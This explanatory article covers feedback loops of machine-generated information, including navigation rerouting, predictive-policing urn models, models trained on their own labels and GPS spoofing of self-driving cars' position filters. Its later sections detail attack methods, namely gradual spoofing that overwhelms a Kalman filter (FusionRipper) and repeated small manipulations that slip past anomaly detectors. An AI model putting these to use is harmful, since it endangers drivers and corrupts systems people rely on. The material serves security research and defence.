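# Feedback loops of machine-generated information in automated decisions, and their security risks

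## What a loop of generated information is

In a feedback loop of machine-generated information, an automated system produces information, a decision is based on it, and the result returns to the system as input. The information may be a car's estimate of its own position, a traffic forecast, a news story written by software, or a note that an AI agent saved for later. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools repeatedly to carry out a task, with each result shaping its next step. Engineers build many of these loops deliberately, and a self-driving car could not stay in its lane without them. But a mistaken estimate or a planted falsehood can also return in the next round looking like fresh data. Control engineers, transport researchers, machine-learning researchers and security specialists have each studied parts of the subject, mostly under different names.

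### From forecast to traffic and back

A navigation service contains all the parts of the loop. Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, describes them from the operator's side. Phones running the app send their locations to the service, which uses them to estimate current traffic. It combines this estimate with records of past traffic to forecast conditions further along the journey. If it predicts a jam ahead, it automatically reroutes the driver. Lau's account ends with the driver arriving on time, but the diverted cars keep sending their locations from the new road, and the service uses those locations in its next forecast. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support (2020)* models the whole loop. The operator gives advice, subscribers drive and report their travel times, and the operator combines these with older observations and sends the updated forecast back to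 the subscribers.

A *measurement* is a reading that a sensor takes; a witness's observation serves the same purpose. *Generated information* is data that a system computes or composes, such as an estimate, a label, a map entry or a text, and that nobody directly measured or witnessed. The forecast jam is generated, and so is the position that each phone reports, because the receiver computes it from the measured arrival times of satellite signals. Even a "current" travel time is only an indirect guide to present conditions. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) points out that a travel time becomes known only when a driver finishes the trip, and the road may have changed by then. A *decision* is the choice of an action based on such information, made by either software or a person.

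*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) takes its account of open and closed loops from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. In a series, each system's output is the next system's input. Systems in parallel receive the same input, and their outputs are then combined. Both arrangements are *open loops*. A *closed loop* has a feedback connection, which returns a system's output to it as input, either directly or through other systems.

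The navigation service can count as an open or closed loop, depending on where one draws its boundary. In *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize current routing as one-way because the forecast ignores the routes the system recommends. Thousands of drivers who leave one place for the same destination at about the same time therefore all get the same road and jam it. The software alone is an open loop, which the cars close by following its routes. Li and colleagues propose feeding the routes back into the forecast so that the software can account for this existing feedback.

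*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls a loop *direct* when a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and *hidden* when two systems influence each other through the world. In one of its examples, one program picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews. A change in either alters what visitors click, and therefore the data that the other receives. The two systems can also belong to different companies. In a hypothetical example, a bug in one investment firm's stock-market model changes its bids and thereby the behaviour of another firm's model. The paper also warns of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's makers. A navigation company can study the direct loop through its own subscribers, but it may not know that a rival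 service is reacting to the cars it has just diverted.

Feedback is *positive* if the loop amplifies the effect of an input and *negative* if the loop weakens it. The terms don't mean good and bad, although Pagan and colleagues found writers who use them that way. A traffic jam forecast creates negative feedback if it keeps drivers off the road and so prevents the jam. House prices can show positive feedback. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes pricing algorithms whose predictions influence real prices, which then influence later predictions, so a prediction that is too high may raise the real price. Negative feedback does not guarantee stability. If drivers all switch to another road because of the same late information, the jam moves with them and the next forecast may send them back. In the simplest case, the outcome depends on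 the *loop gain*, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies an error. The error grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

### Five places where a decision can come back

Pagan and colleagues sort loops by the part of the system that the decision changes. They reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions about people and fitted the examples to a single pipeline. A person from some population enters the pipeline with real characteristics that the system cannot observe. The system records observable features, predicts an outcome and makes a decision. Later it may record the actual outcome and retrain on it. The table lists their five kinds of loop, each with a counterpart for the navigation service, where a road takes the place of the person.

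| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | Counterpart in navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | Non-native speakers, whom a voice assistant understands poorly, stop using it | Drivers who get bad advice delete the app, and their roads drop out of the data |
| Individual | The real characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinion | Regular diversions turn a quiet street into a busy one |
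| Feature | The observable characteristics | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | Fewer phones on a road make its recorded speed less accurate |
| Outcome | The result that the system set out to predict | A high interest rate, charged because of a predicted default, makes default likelier | A forecast jam never forms because drivers avoided it |
| Model | The data for retraining | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan | The service learns travel times mainly for roads it recommends |

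An outcome loop closes only if the system uses the altered outcome again, for instance in retraining. Several loops can also run at once. For example, a lender's decision may change a borrower's finances, credit score and chance of default, as well as the lender's next training set.

Not all five kinds of loop do harm. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system (software that picks content for each user) with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them less interested in the item on offer. Users left if they got no recommendation, and the simulation drew their replacements in proportion to the groups' current shares. After 10,000 steps the less interested group had fallen from 504 members to 89. In another run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a feature loop reduced that error to about zero because each round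 brought in new and accurate information about what users liked. These are toy simulations with rules that the researchers chose, so the figures are weak evidence about any real platform, but they show that a loop can remove an error as well as entrench one.

Pagan and colleagues add the *adversarial* loop, in which the people being judged react strategically to earlier decisions. For example, a student drills for an admission test without becoming better qualified, or a borrower opens several credit lines to improve a score. The loop is an adversarial feature loop if the action changes only what the system observes, and an adversarial individual loop if, say, the student actually learns more.

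This scheme was made for fairness research and needs extending to cover estimates, maps and text. In the diagram by Pagan and colleagues, feedback can reach every block except the one that computes the prediction. A car's navigation software starts each new position estimate from the previous one, before any decision intervenes, and this step has no obvious place in the diagram. Map entries outlast the drive that produced them, and other vehicles consult them. Text spreads even further. Kolt and colleagues describe how language models' output enters public data collections and then the training data of later models, and they expect new loops in which AI models evaluate other AI models.

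The other gap concerns attackers, who can exploit a loop they did not build and need not be among the people the system judges. Pagan and colleagues separate feedback loops from attacks because, they say, loops do not arise from malicious manipulation. The adversaries they consider are people who want a better decision for themselves.

### Where the definition stops

With those additions, a loop of generated information is a closed loop in which at least one link is generated information and the system uses what comes back. This definition excludes some things that look similar.

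A one-way chain of errors can do wide damage without forming a loop. Sculley and colleagues describe "correction cascades", in which engineers train one model to adjust the output of another, then a further model to adjust the adjustment. An error at the start passes through every stage, but only once. Kolt and colleagues write that a minor defect in a foundation model, a large model on which many separate applications rest, can propagate into all of them. The chain becomes a loop only if something from those applications gets back into the model.

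A prediction can also change what happens without ever returning as data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews research on "performative prediction", the study of models that influence what they forecast. In one case, a hospital model estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If no model ever uses the record of that death, the prediction has helped bring about the outcome it forecast, but there is no loop. If the hospital retrains the model on the record, the loop closes and the death counts as evidence that the model was right. A forecast of readmission to hospital can have the opposite effect, because a high-risk score triggers follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A model retrained on such cases could learn to rate similar patients as low-risk.

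A single false input also differs from a loop. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) tested false reports on Waze, a map service that relies on its users' data. On roads with no other Waze users, one simulated slow car made a traffic jam appear on the map. The jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove by, and disappeared within two to five minutes once the pooled speed returned to normal. The same limit applied on Google Maps when the artist Simon Weckert took 99 phones along a street in a handcart. According to Android Authority, a vehicle that passed at normal speed made the map show normal traffic again.

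Up to that point there is only false input. Rerouting adds the loop, because the service diverts the drivers whose phones would have shown that the road was clear and so helped correct the error. Neither demonstration measured how much this prolongs the error. Wang and colleagues chose empty rural roads in the small hours to avoid affecting real drivers, and their results describe Waze as it worked about a decade ago.

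An ordinary thermostat is a closed loop, since the heater warms the room and the thermometer registers the change. It is not a loop of generated information, because the switch acts on a measurement and nothing in the loop produces an estimate or forecast. A thermostat that forecasts when people will be at home, and retrains on how they respond to the heating it set, is a loop of generated information.

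A spell-checker with a fixed dictionary is an open loop, no matter how many documents it changes. The loop closes if its maker updates the dictionary from users' finished texts. When the spell-checker wrongly corrects a rare surname and hurried writers miss the mistake, the next update treats the wrong spelling as an example of correct usage.

Whether the news robot is part of a loop depends on what information it takes in. Suppose it publishes a mistakenly gloomy story about a company, a trading program reads the story and sells, and the share price falls. If the robot writes only from the company's published accounts, the fall doesn't affect its later stories. If it also reports on share prices, the fall leads to its next gloomy story, and the two programs form a hidden loop in the sense of Sculley and colleagues. Neither of the firms running the programs designed the loop or could find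 it by inspecting its own software.

### Who may attack a loop, and through what

*PRADA* (2024) lists four kinds of possible attackers against a navigation service: outsiders who invent many fake users, people who take over real users' devices, people who intercept wireless messages on their way to the service, and insiders, such as employees or contractors, who can alter its data. The fake users request routes but never drive them, so real traffic differs from what the service expects.

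An attacker may control a *sensor signal*. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) raises the possibility of tampering with a roadside traffic sensor. An attacker can also use GPS spoofing, sending false satellite-navigation signals so that a receiver computes the wrong position. Another target is a *participant's message*, which Wang and colleagues controlled in their simulated cars and which a hostile vehicle could use to report an obstacle that is not there. Almost anyone can put false information on a *public web page*, which a language model may look up or a later model may train on. Changing a *stored file*, such as a map, a dataset or an agent's saved notes, usually takes an insider or a break-in, unless the system itself saves a falsehood it read elsewhere.

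An attacker may also falsify the generated information as it leaves the system. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) models an attack that lowers the displayed travel time of every route through certain busy roads by a fraction γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.3, a route that takes 20 minutes appears to take 14. Drivers who believe the false times choose different routes, which changes the real traffic, and the service then measures that traffic correctly. The paper presents this as a deliberately extreme test and leaves out the platform's defences, so it does not show that anyone could do this to a working service.

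A loop can give the attacker four things that a single false input cannot. The first is growth, because each trip round the loop enlarges a small falsehood. The second is persistence, because the system keeps supplying the falsehood after the attacker stops. The third is spread to other systems that use the output, as when Wang and colleagues' fake accidents on Waze appeared on Google Maps without verification. The fourth is false confirmation, in which consequences or copies of the falsehood return through trusted channels, where checks on inputs may miss them, and pass for *independent evidence*. Evidence is independent if its errors do not share a cause with the errors of the other evidence.

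## When an error in a loop grows, settles or dies out

In the simplest case, two numbers determine how large a falsehood becomes inside a loop and how long it lasts. Let e(t) be the error in round t, for instance the number of minutes by which a traffic forecast is wrong. The error in the next round is

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + b

where g is the loop gain and b is the new error that enters in each round. The new error may come from a faulty sensor, a skewed dataset or an attacker.

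Suppose one error of size 1 enters the loop and no further error follows, so b is 0. After t rounds, the error's size is g^t. After 20 rounds, it is about 0.12 if the gain is 0.9 and about 6.7 if the gain is 1.1, so a difference of 0.2 in the gain makes the error about 55 times as large.

If a falsehood of size 1 enters every round and the gain is 0.9, the error rises from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and eventually settles at 10. At that level, the loop removes a tenth of the error each round, which equals the 1 that enters. For any gain g between 0 and 1, the error settles at b/(1 − g), where b is the size of the falsehood entering each round.

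| Loop gain | One error of size 1, after 20 rounds | An error of 1 added every round, after 20 rounds | Where the repeated error settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 18.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | Nowhere |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 57.3 | Nowhere |

An attacker can therefore exploit even a stable loop, because it multiplies a small manipulation that the attacker repeats every round. At a gain of 0.9, adding 1 each round pushes the total error towards 10. An anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when data differ too much from what the system expects, misses this if it checks only each new input and tolerates deviations of up to 2. About 1.2 of the 10 still remains 20 rounds after the attacker stops.

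A gain can also be negative, which means the error changes sign each round, as when all drivers leave one road and jam the other. The error's size follows the same rule as with a positive gain, so the swings die out at a gain of −0.9 and get wider at −1.1.

### Where the simple model fails

In the recurrence, an error can grow forever, but real quantities have limits. A share of patrols can't exceed 100%, and a speed can't fall below zero. Pagan and colleagues point out that positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, where effects stay proportional to their causes. Saturation, when a quantity hits a ceiling, can stabilize a positive loop, and engineers use it this way in signal amplifiers. "Stable" here means only that the system settles at a predictable point, which may be badly wrong.

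Delays can turn a good correction into a harmful one. Take a system that subtracts 1.1 times the error it measures each round. If it uses the current error, an error of 1 becomes −0.1, then 0.01, and is soon negligible. If it uses the error from one round earlier, the error swings back and forth, with successive swings that peak at −1.2, 1.43 and −1.69 and keep growing. Traffic services face this problem because they learn a travel time only after the trip.

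Many systems also act only when an estimate crosses a threshold, so an error has no effect until it pushes the estimate across, and then it has its full effect. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender showed an item to users whose predicted interest exceeded 0.5. Users' interest rose if they saw the item and fell if they didn't, so users who started on different sides of the threshold drifted to opposite extremes. An attacker may therefore need to push an estimate across the threshold only once. The effect can last longer if the system switches off at a different level from the one at which it switched on, a property called hysteresis. For example, a service that closes a road after ten hazard reports and reopens it only when none remain will keep it closed long after most of the false reports have expired.

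The gain may also change with the state of the system. For the false jams on Waze, it was close to 1 on an empty road and far lower once normal traffic came through. A service that reroutes drivers away from a false jam therefore raises the gain by reducing normal traffic on the road.

### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

Predictive policing shows the effect such a changing gain can have. Police forces use software to forecast where crime will occur, and they send patrols there. One product, PredPol, borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquakes. A recorded crime raises the forecast for the same area, and the effect fades with time, like aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an objection to this analogy: seismographs are everywhere, so they record an earthquake wherever it happens. But crimes that officers discover themselves enter the records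 only where officers go.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this loop to an urn model, a standard device in probability theory. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B.

1. The urn contains red balls for crimes on record in A and black balls for crimes on record in B.
2. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
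3. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour.
4. The next day's draw uses the new contents.

Even under the favourable assumption that officers find crime at its true rate in the areas they visit, the urn model does not recover that rate. If both areas have the same amount of crime, the long-run share of patrols sent to A is random, and the odds of each share depend only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. With one of each, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If an officer instead chose an area by tossing a fair coin each day, the data would show that the two areas have equal crime.

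If the crime rates in A and B differ at all, the share of patrols sent to the area with the higher rate tends to 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove this for rates of 10% in A and 11% in B. When the urn holds equal numbers of both colours, B receives 0.11/0.21, or 52.4%, of the new balls. Once B makes up 52.4% of the urn, it receives 54.8% of the new balls. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps growing.

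The proof concerns the limit after infinitely many rounds, and the urn may take extremely long to get near it. By a rough calculation from the average drift, two areas that start with equal records would need their combined records to grow more than ten-billion-fold before B held 90% of them. The process is faster when crime rates differ more. It is also faster when the system drops old records, because each new find then makes up a larger share of what remains. PredPol does this by basing its forecasts on a limited window of past data.

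Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model, with forgetting, on data from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379). Estimates of actual drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In simulations of 1,000 days, the model converged on sending all patrols to the first area.

Residents report crimes no matter where officers patrol, so their reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. If these reports and crimes found on patrol carry equal weight, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. If crimes found on patrol carry 90% of the weight, the area gets about 78%.

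One correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software discards 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, and patrols make 900 visits to A and 100 to B. They find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and after the discarding, 9 remain from each. An alternative is to keep every crime but give it less weight the more often patrols visit the area, as survey statisticians do for people who had a higher chance of being in the sample. Crimes reported by residents don't need this correction, so the system counts them in full.

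The method filters the input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the software's code. When Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol 300 times, its forecasts varied wildly from run to run. With filtered input, they varied around the correct ratio. But the correction assumes that the crimes officers find and residents report reflect actual crime. If residents of one area rarely call the police, or officers there record offences they would ignore elsewhere, the filter cannot detect this, and the researchers say it might stop working.

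More recent work covers other cities and algorithms. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated about a year of patrols in Baltimore and found that they were spread less evenly across neighbourhoods on the last day than on the first. This agrees with the urn model, though this too is a simulation, not a record of actual policing.

### Models that label their own training data

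Patrols affect which facts get recorded. A model can also write the records itself. For example, people may post photos that software has tagged, and the software's maker may later collect those tagged photos to train the next version. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies this case. In each round, people add m correctly labelled examples to the dataset, the current model labels another k, and a new model trains on everything collected so far.

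Their main result depends on a property they call consistent calibration. A training method is consistently calibrated if, on average, the bias of a model's output differs from the bias of its training data by at most a small amount δ. This must hold whatever labels the data contain, because the labels change as the loop runs. For example, a set of photos of women in hospitals might show two thirds nurses and one third doctors, with nothing visible to distinguish them. A model that always gives the likeliest answer labels them all nurses, so the next dataset contains too many nurses. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time gets more individual photos wrong but keeps the proportions right.

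Taori and Hashimoto prove that, if this amount doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the total bias cannot exceed δ·(m + k)/m. The recurrence gives the same bound. A calibrated model passes on the bias in its data and adds at most δ, so b is δ. The correct human labels then dilute the result, and only the fraction k/(m + k) carries over to the next round, so this fraction is the gain g. With these values, b/(1 − g) equals δ·(m + k)/m. If the model labels half of the new examples, the bias can reach twice δ, and if it labels 80%, five times δ. Without any new human labels, the gain is 1 and there is no finite bound.

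In the experiments, how much the error grew depended heavily on the size of δ. In a set of small images, half of which showed dogs, the first model was already well calibrated. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset had grown from 50,000 to 500,000 examples, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the error.

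In photos of people in everyday activities, by contrast, the error grew. Taori and Hashimoto picked activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people had the label "female". The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. Multiplying that gap of 20 points by two or by five puts the bound above 100%, so it sets no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the share of "female" predictions had risen to 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels, and to 97% when it supplied 80% of them. For activities with mostly male labels, the predictions shifted toward "male".

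The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. The researchers counted the quotation marks in its output as a sign of repetitive text. When the model picked its words at random, in proportion to their probability, the average number rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely continuation as a whole, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted bound. The bound could fail because the researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and later models might be less well calibrated. Training GPT-2 for five times as long, so that it nearly memorized its examples, cut the final number from 5.7 to 0.8, but it is not a very practical fix because it also made the model far worse at predicting new text.

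Newer experiments suggest that growth is less common than feared. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), the traits of language models trained repeatedly on their own output mostly stayed the same or faded. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) Traits did grow in some runs with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers in which one counts as better. In those runs the model's output also got worse overall, and the growth vanished when each cycle started again from the original model. According to the paper, a company that keeps updating a model on user feedback can still easily amplify a trait that the feedback rewards. In the recurrence, the users then supply a new b in every round.

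Starting each round from the original model does not help in every loop. Taori and Hashimoto also reset GPT-2 each round, but the repetition still grew because it was stored in the dataset.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound from one model generation to the next, because people adopt the biases of the models they work with and their decisions then enter the next model's data. As evidence, it cites studies in which many biases were stronger in newer models. A feedback loop could explain this, but so could differences in size, data and training methods between successive models.

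### When a shrinking error is a bad sign

A loop can also hide its error from the people who test the system. In *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, Khritankov (2021) simulated a service that estimates house prices, starting from real data on Boston homes. In each sale, the buyer and seller followed the estimate with probability p and otherwise used the original price. When they followed it, the simulation drew the sale price at random from around the estimate, with a parameter s controlling the spread. Each new sale replaced the oldest one in the dataset, and the model retrained periodically.

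Khritankov held back a quarter of the current data from each new model's training and tested the model on it, which is normally a sound precaution. He scored the models by R², the share of the variation in prices that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. R² rose towards 1 over the rounds, and faster when more people followed the estimates. But the test data increasingly consisted of the model's earlier predictions, so a high score was little evidence of how well the model could predict what the houses would have sold for without the service. Suppose the service values a home at 330,000 dollars that would otherwise have sold for 300,000, and the buyer pays the estimate. The recorded error is zero, and the next model is trained on a price that is 30,000 dollars too high.

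When fewer than half of people followed the estimates, the score sometimes never reached 1 and could fall, because people's random deviations added noise to the data. Khritankov suggests looking for a loop whenever p may exceed 0.5 and s may be below 1. He also proposes running a simple reference model alongside the real one and treating a steady improvement in its score as a warning. Better data could also improve the score, so the warning is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that there is a loop.

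A later paper, *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024), treats the whole cycle of predicting, recording and retraining as one operation on the distribution of the data. It gives conditions under which the gap between predictions and recorded values shrinks to nothing or spreads without limit, and a third case in which it stays the same. In simulations, the gap vanished when everyone copied the predictions exactly, spread when everyone used them but strayed widely, with s at 3, and barely changed when only one person in ten used them. For the class of loops the paper analyses, if the rules stay the same, the spread of the gap changes by a constant factor each round, like an error in the recurrence with b at 0. In one experimental set-up, some runs matched this prediction well, while others showed two phases with different factors.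 The tests covered only artificial data and linear models. *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems* (Khritankov, 2023) also reports simulations with real-world data and uses them to estimate how far a loop shifts the data.

Later research supports the warning about testing. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, explains that tests on a fixed dataset can detect an existing bias, but only a live or simulated system can show the bias growing. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* proposes a method for distinguishing changes that a model has caused in its own data from changes with other causes. The method did well on synthetic and partly synthetic data streams, but these results don't show how useful it would be in a working service.

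### What decides whether a loop removes an error

Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can reduce bias as well as reinforce it. Besides the run in which fresh clicks corrected the underestimated group's scores, they simulated one in which the recommender learned only from users it had shown the item to. Its error for the more interested group soon fell to almost zero. Its error for the less interested group lasted much longer, and fell only because random variation occasionally made a member of that group look interested enough to get a recommendation.

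In a third run, the model began unbiased and ended biased. A recommendation raised a user's chance of clicking by 20 percentage points, and the lack of one lowered it by the same amount. The model learned to predict these altered clicks correctly, so its estimates of users' real interest ended up about 0.2 too high or too low.

What separates these cases is how much new evidence comes in and how far the system's own output has shaped it. Suppose a system moves its estimate a fraction w of the way towards each new observation, and each observation repeats a fraction c of the system's current error. The gain is then

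g = 1 − w·(1 − c)

With w at 0.2, the gain is 0.8 if the system does not influence its observations (c = 0), and the error dies out. If the observations repeat half of the error, the gain is 0.9. If they match the estimate (c = 1), as when every buyer pays the predicted price, the gain is 1 and the error stays the same. If they exaggerate the error, with c at 1.5, the gain is 1.1 and the error grows. A system that receives no observations has a w of 0, so its gain is also 1. This happens when a police department stops patrolling an area where nobody reports crimes.

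So a loop removes an error if it keeps taking in observations that repeat less than all of that error and are otherwise accurate. If each observation is off by a further constant amount β, the error settles at β/(1 − c). In the recommender with altered clicks, β was 0.2 and c was about 0, so the formula gives an error of about 0.2, which matches the simulation. An attacker who can shift every observation by 1 eventually produces an error of 1 if the observations are otherwise independent of the system, and an error of 10 if they repeat nine tenths of its existing error. The final error does not depend on w, the weight given to each new observation, so lowering w delays the attack but does not reduce the error it eventually causes.

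## Self-driving cars that trust their own position estimate over their sensors

A self-driving car's software recalculates w, the weight it gives to a new observation, for every sensor reading. It sets w to zero when a reading is too far from the car's estimated position. This rule protects the car from faulty sensors, but it also allows *self-confirmation*, in which a system judges new evidence by an estimate that already contains an error. Once the error is large enough, the software discards accurate readings because they are too far from its estimate.

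### How a car combines its sensors

A car that drives without human supervision must determine its position to within centimetres, because its software plans and steers on a detailed map. No single sensor can reliably provide that accuracy. GPS works almost anywhere outdoors, but the atmosphere and reflections from buildings distort its signals. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures the shape of the surroundings, and software matches the scan to a stored map. The match is precise in good conditions but poor in rain or fog, or where the map is out of date. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software uses these measurements to compute how far the car has moved, but small errors add up.

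Most systems combine these sources in a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the car's position, speed and orientation, called the *state estimate*. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues found Kalman filters in 14 of 18 papers on this kind of sensor fusion from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, still gives a variant of the filter as the typical example.

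The filter stores the estimate and its variance, a measure of uncertainty equal to the square of the typical error. For a position along a line, each round has three steps.

1. *Prediction.* The filter uses the motion sensors to compute where the car should be now. It raises the variance, to a value P, because the motion readings are imprecise.
2. *Outlier test.* A reading from GPS or the laser system arrives with its own variance, R, and lies a distance d from the prediction. The filter computes the score d²/(P + R). If the score exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841, the filter discards the reading or reduces its influence.
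3. *Update.* If the reading passes, the filter moves the estimate towards it by the fraction K = P/(P + R) of the distance. The variance falls to (1 − K)·P.

If the stated variances are right, random noise pushes the score above 3.841 only 5% of the time. The fraction K is the *Kalman gain*, which serves as the weight w. It differs from the loop gain, which is 1 − K when the readings are accurate.

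Suppose P and R are both 0.5 (in square metres), so K is 0.5. If the estimate is wrong by 1 m, an accurate reading scores 1² / 1 = 1, so it passes and the update halves the error. If the estimate is wrong by 3 m, an accurate reading scores 3² / 1 = 9, and the filter rejects it. The loop gain is then 1, so the error remains. With these values, the filter accepts an accurate reading only while the estimate's error is below 1.96 m. The score depends on the distance between the reading and the estimate, so it can't show which of them is wrong.

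If the filter rejected every reading, the problem would eventually correct itself. Each prediction adds variance, and once P reached about 1.84, the accurate reading would score less than 3.841 and pass. A false GPS signal can prevent this, because false readings close to the estimate pass the test and each one lowers the variance again. The formula for the new variance contains R but not the reading, so a false reading reduces the filter's uncertainty just as much as a true one.

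### How a false signal takes over

GPS spoofing works because a receiver locks onto the stronger of two similar signals, and civilian GPS signals traditionally carry no proof of their origin. Newer signals include cryptographic authentication. But *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most self-driving cars now in use have older receivers that cannot process it. (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation, including GPS.) Authentication also would not prevent replay attacks, in which an attacker records genuine signals and retransmits them.

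The outlier test does block crude spoofing. In the example above, a sudden false jump of 3 m away from a correct estimate also scores 9 and fails. A gradual attack has a better chance. Suppose that P is 0.5 before each reading, and that the attacker always places the GPS position 1.5 m to the right of the current estimate. Each false reading scores 2.25, passes and moves the estimate by 0.75 m. An accurate laser reading then follows, and the outcome depends on its variance:

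- With a laser variance of 0.5, each laser reading halves the error. The error approaches 1.5 m before each laser reading and 0.75 m after it. The laser readings always pass, so the error never gets any larger.
- With a laser variance of 4.5, each laser reading removes only a tenth of the error. In the ninth round the error reaches 4.6 m, the laser reading scores 4.2 and the filter rejects it. From then on nothing opposes the false signal, and the error grows by 0.75 m every round.

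Shen and colleagues call the second outcome the *take-over effect*. The laser readings are accurate in both cases, and only the uncertainty attached to them differs. Real filters for self-driving cars use much smaller variances and also estimate speed and orientation, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

An error in the position estimate becomes dangerous because the software uses that estimate to steer. The software tries to keep the car in the centre of its lane, and Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, corrects the steering about 100 times a second. If the estimate drifts to the right, the software steers left until the estimate is back in the centre. The real car is then off-centre to the left by the same amount, but the estimate still shows it driving correctly.

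Working cameras don't necessarily prevent this. In Apollo and similar systems, the camera software looks for obstacles, and only the localization software checks whether the car has left its lane. *SoK* (2025), another survey, describes the same sequence, in which a false GPS position dominates the fusion, causes a planning error, and sends the car off the road.

### Tests on Baidu's filter

Shen and colleagues did the original study of this effect on Apollo's own filter, which Baidu releases as a compiled program without source code. They first tested how much harm an ideal attacker could do. They took a four-minute sensor recording from a drive in Sunnyvale, California, divided it into overlapping ten-second windows and searched each window for the false GPS positions that would shift the position estimate furthest.

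In 71% of the windows, even these best-case attacks shifted the estimate by less than 50 cm. A car needs to stray about 90 cm to leave a local road and about 2.4 m to end up in the oncoming lane, so fusion protects the car most of the time. The outlier test limited the shift from the first false reading to about 6 cm. The laser system delivered five readings for every one from GPS, so it corrected most of the shift before the next false reading arrived.

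In 14% of the windows, however, the error exceeded 2 m, and in all of these it grew exponentially, much as it did when the researchers removed the laser readings. The filter's internal scores showed that this happened because the laser readings had become outliers towards the end of these windows and no longer corrected the position estimate.

The researchers also generated artificial data for a car driving straight at a constant speed, with no sensor noise. The error in that data never exceeded 7.6 cm, so the weakness seems to come from ordinary imperfections in real data. They compared windows with and without a take-over to find out which imperfections mattered. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter's variance, P, was large at the start, and about 12 times as high when the laser system reported a large variance, R. These are correlations, but they fit the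 equations. A filter with a large P gives more weight to every reading, including a false one, and a laser reading with a large R corrects less of the resulting error. In the artificial data, raising either variance also increased the error that two false readings could cause.

An attacker cannot see these variances from outside the car or choose when they will be large. In FusionRipper, the attack that the researchers built, the attacker therefore begins with a small false shift and watches how the car moves in its lane. If the car strays unusually far, the filter is probably in a period of low confidence, so the attacker increases the shift.

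When the attack could last two minutes, FusionRipper moved the estimate far enough to send the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on six recordings, and into oncoming traffic in at least 91.3%. It succeeded within 35 seconds on average. Random false positions succeeded in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts, respectively, on the Sunnyvale recording. FusionRipper's average success rate remained above 91% even when success required an error of 10 m, as expected if nothing corrects the estimate after a take-over.

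### How far the results reach

The headline success rates come from the attack settings that worked best on each recording, which a real attacker would not know in advance. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings from other recordings made with the same vehicle, the average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The attacker also has to follow the car and measure its position to within a few centimetres. When measurement errors were three times as large as expected, the success rate on the Sunnyvale recording dropped from 98% to 84.3% for making the car leave the road, and from 97% to 74.2% for making it reach the oncoming lane.

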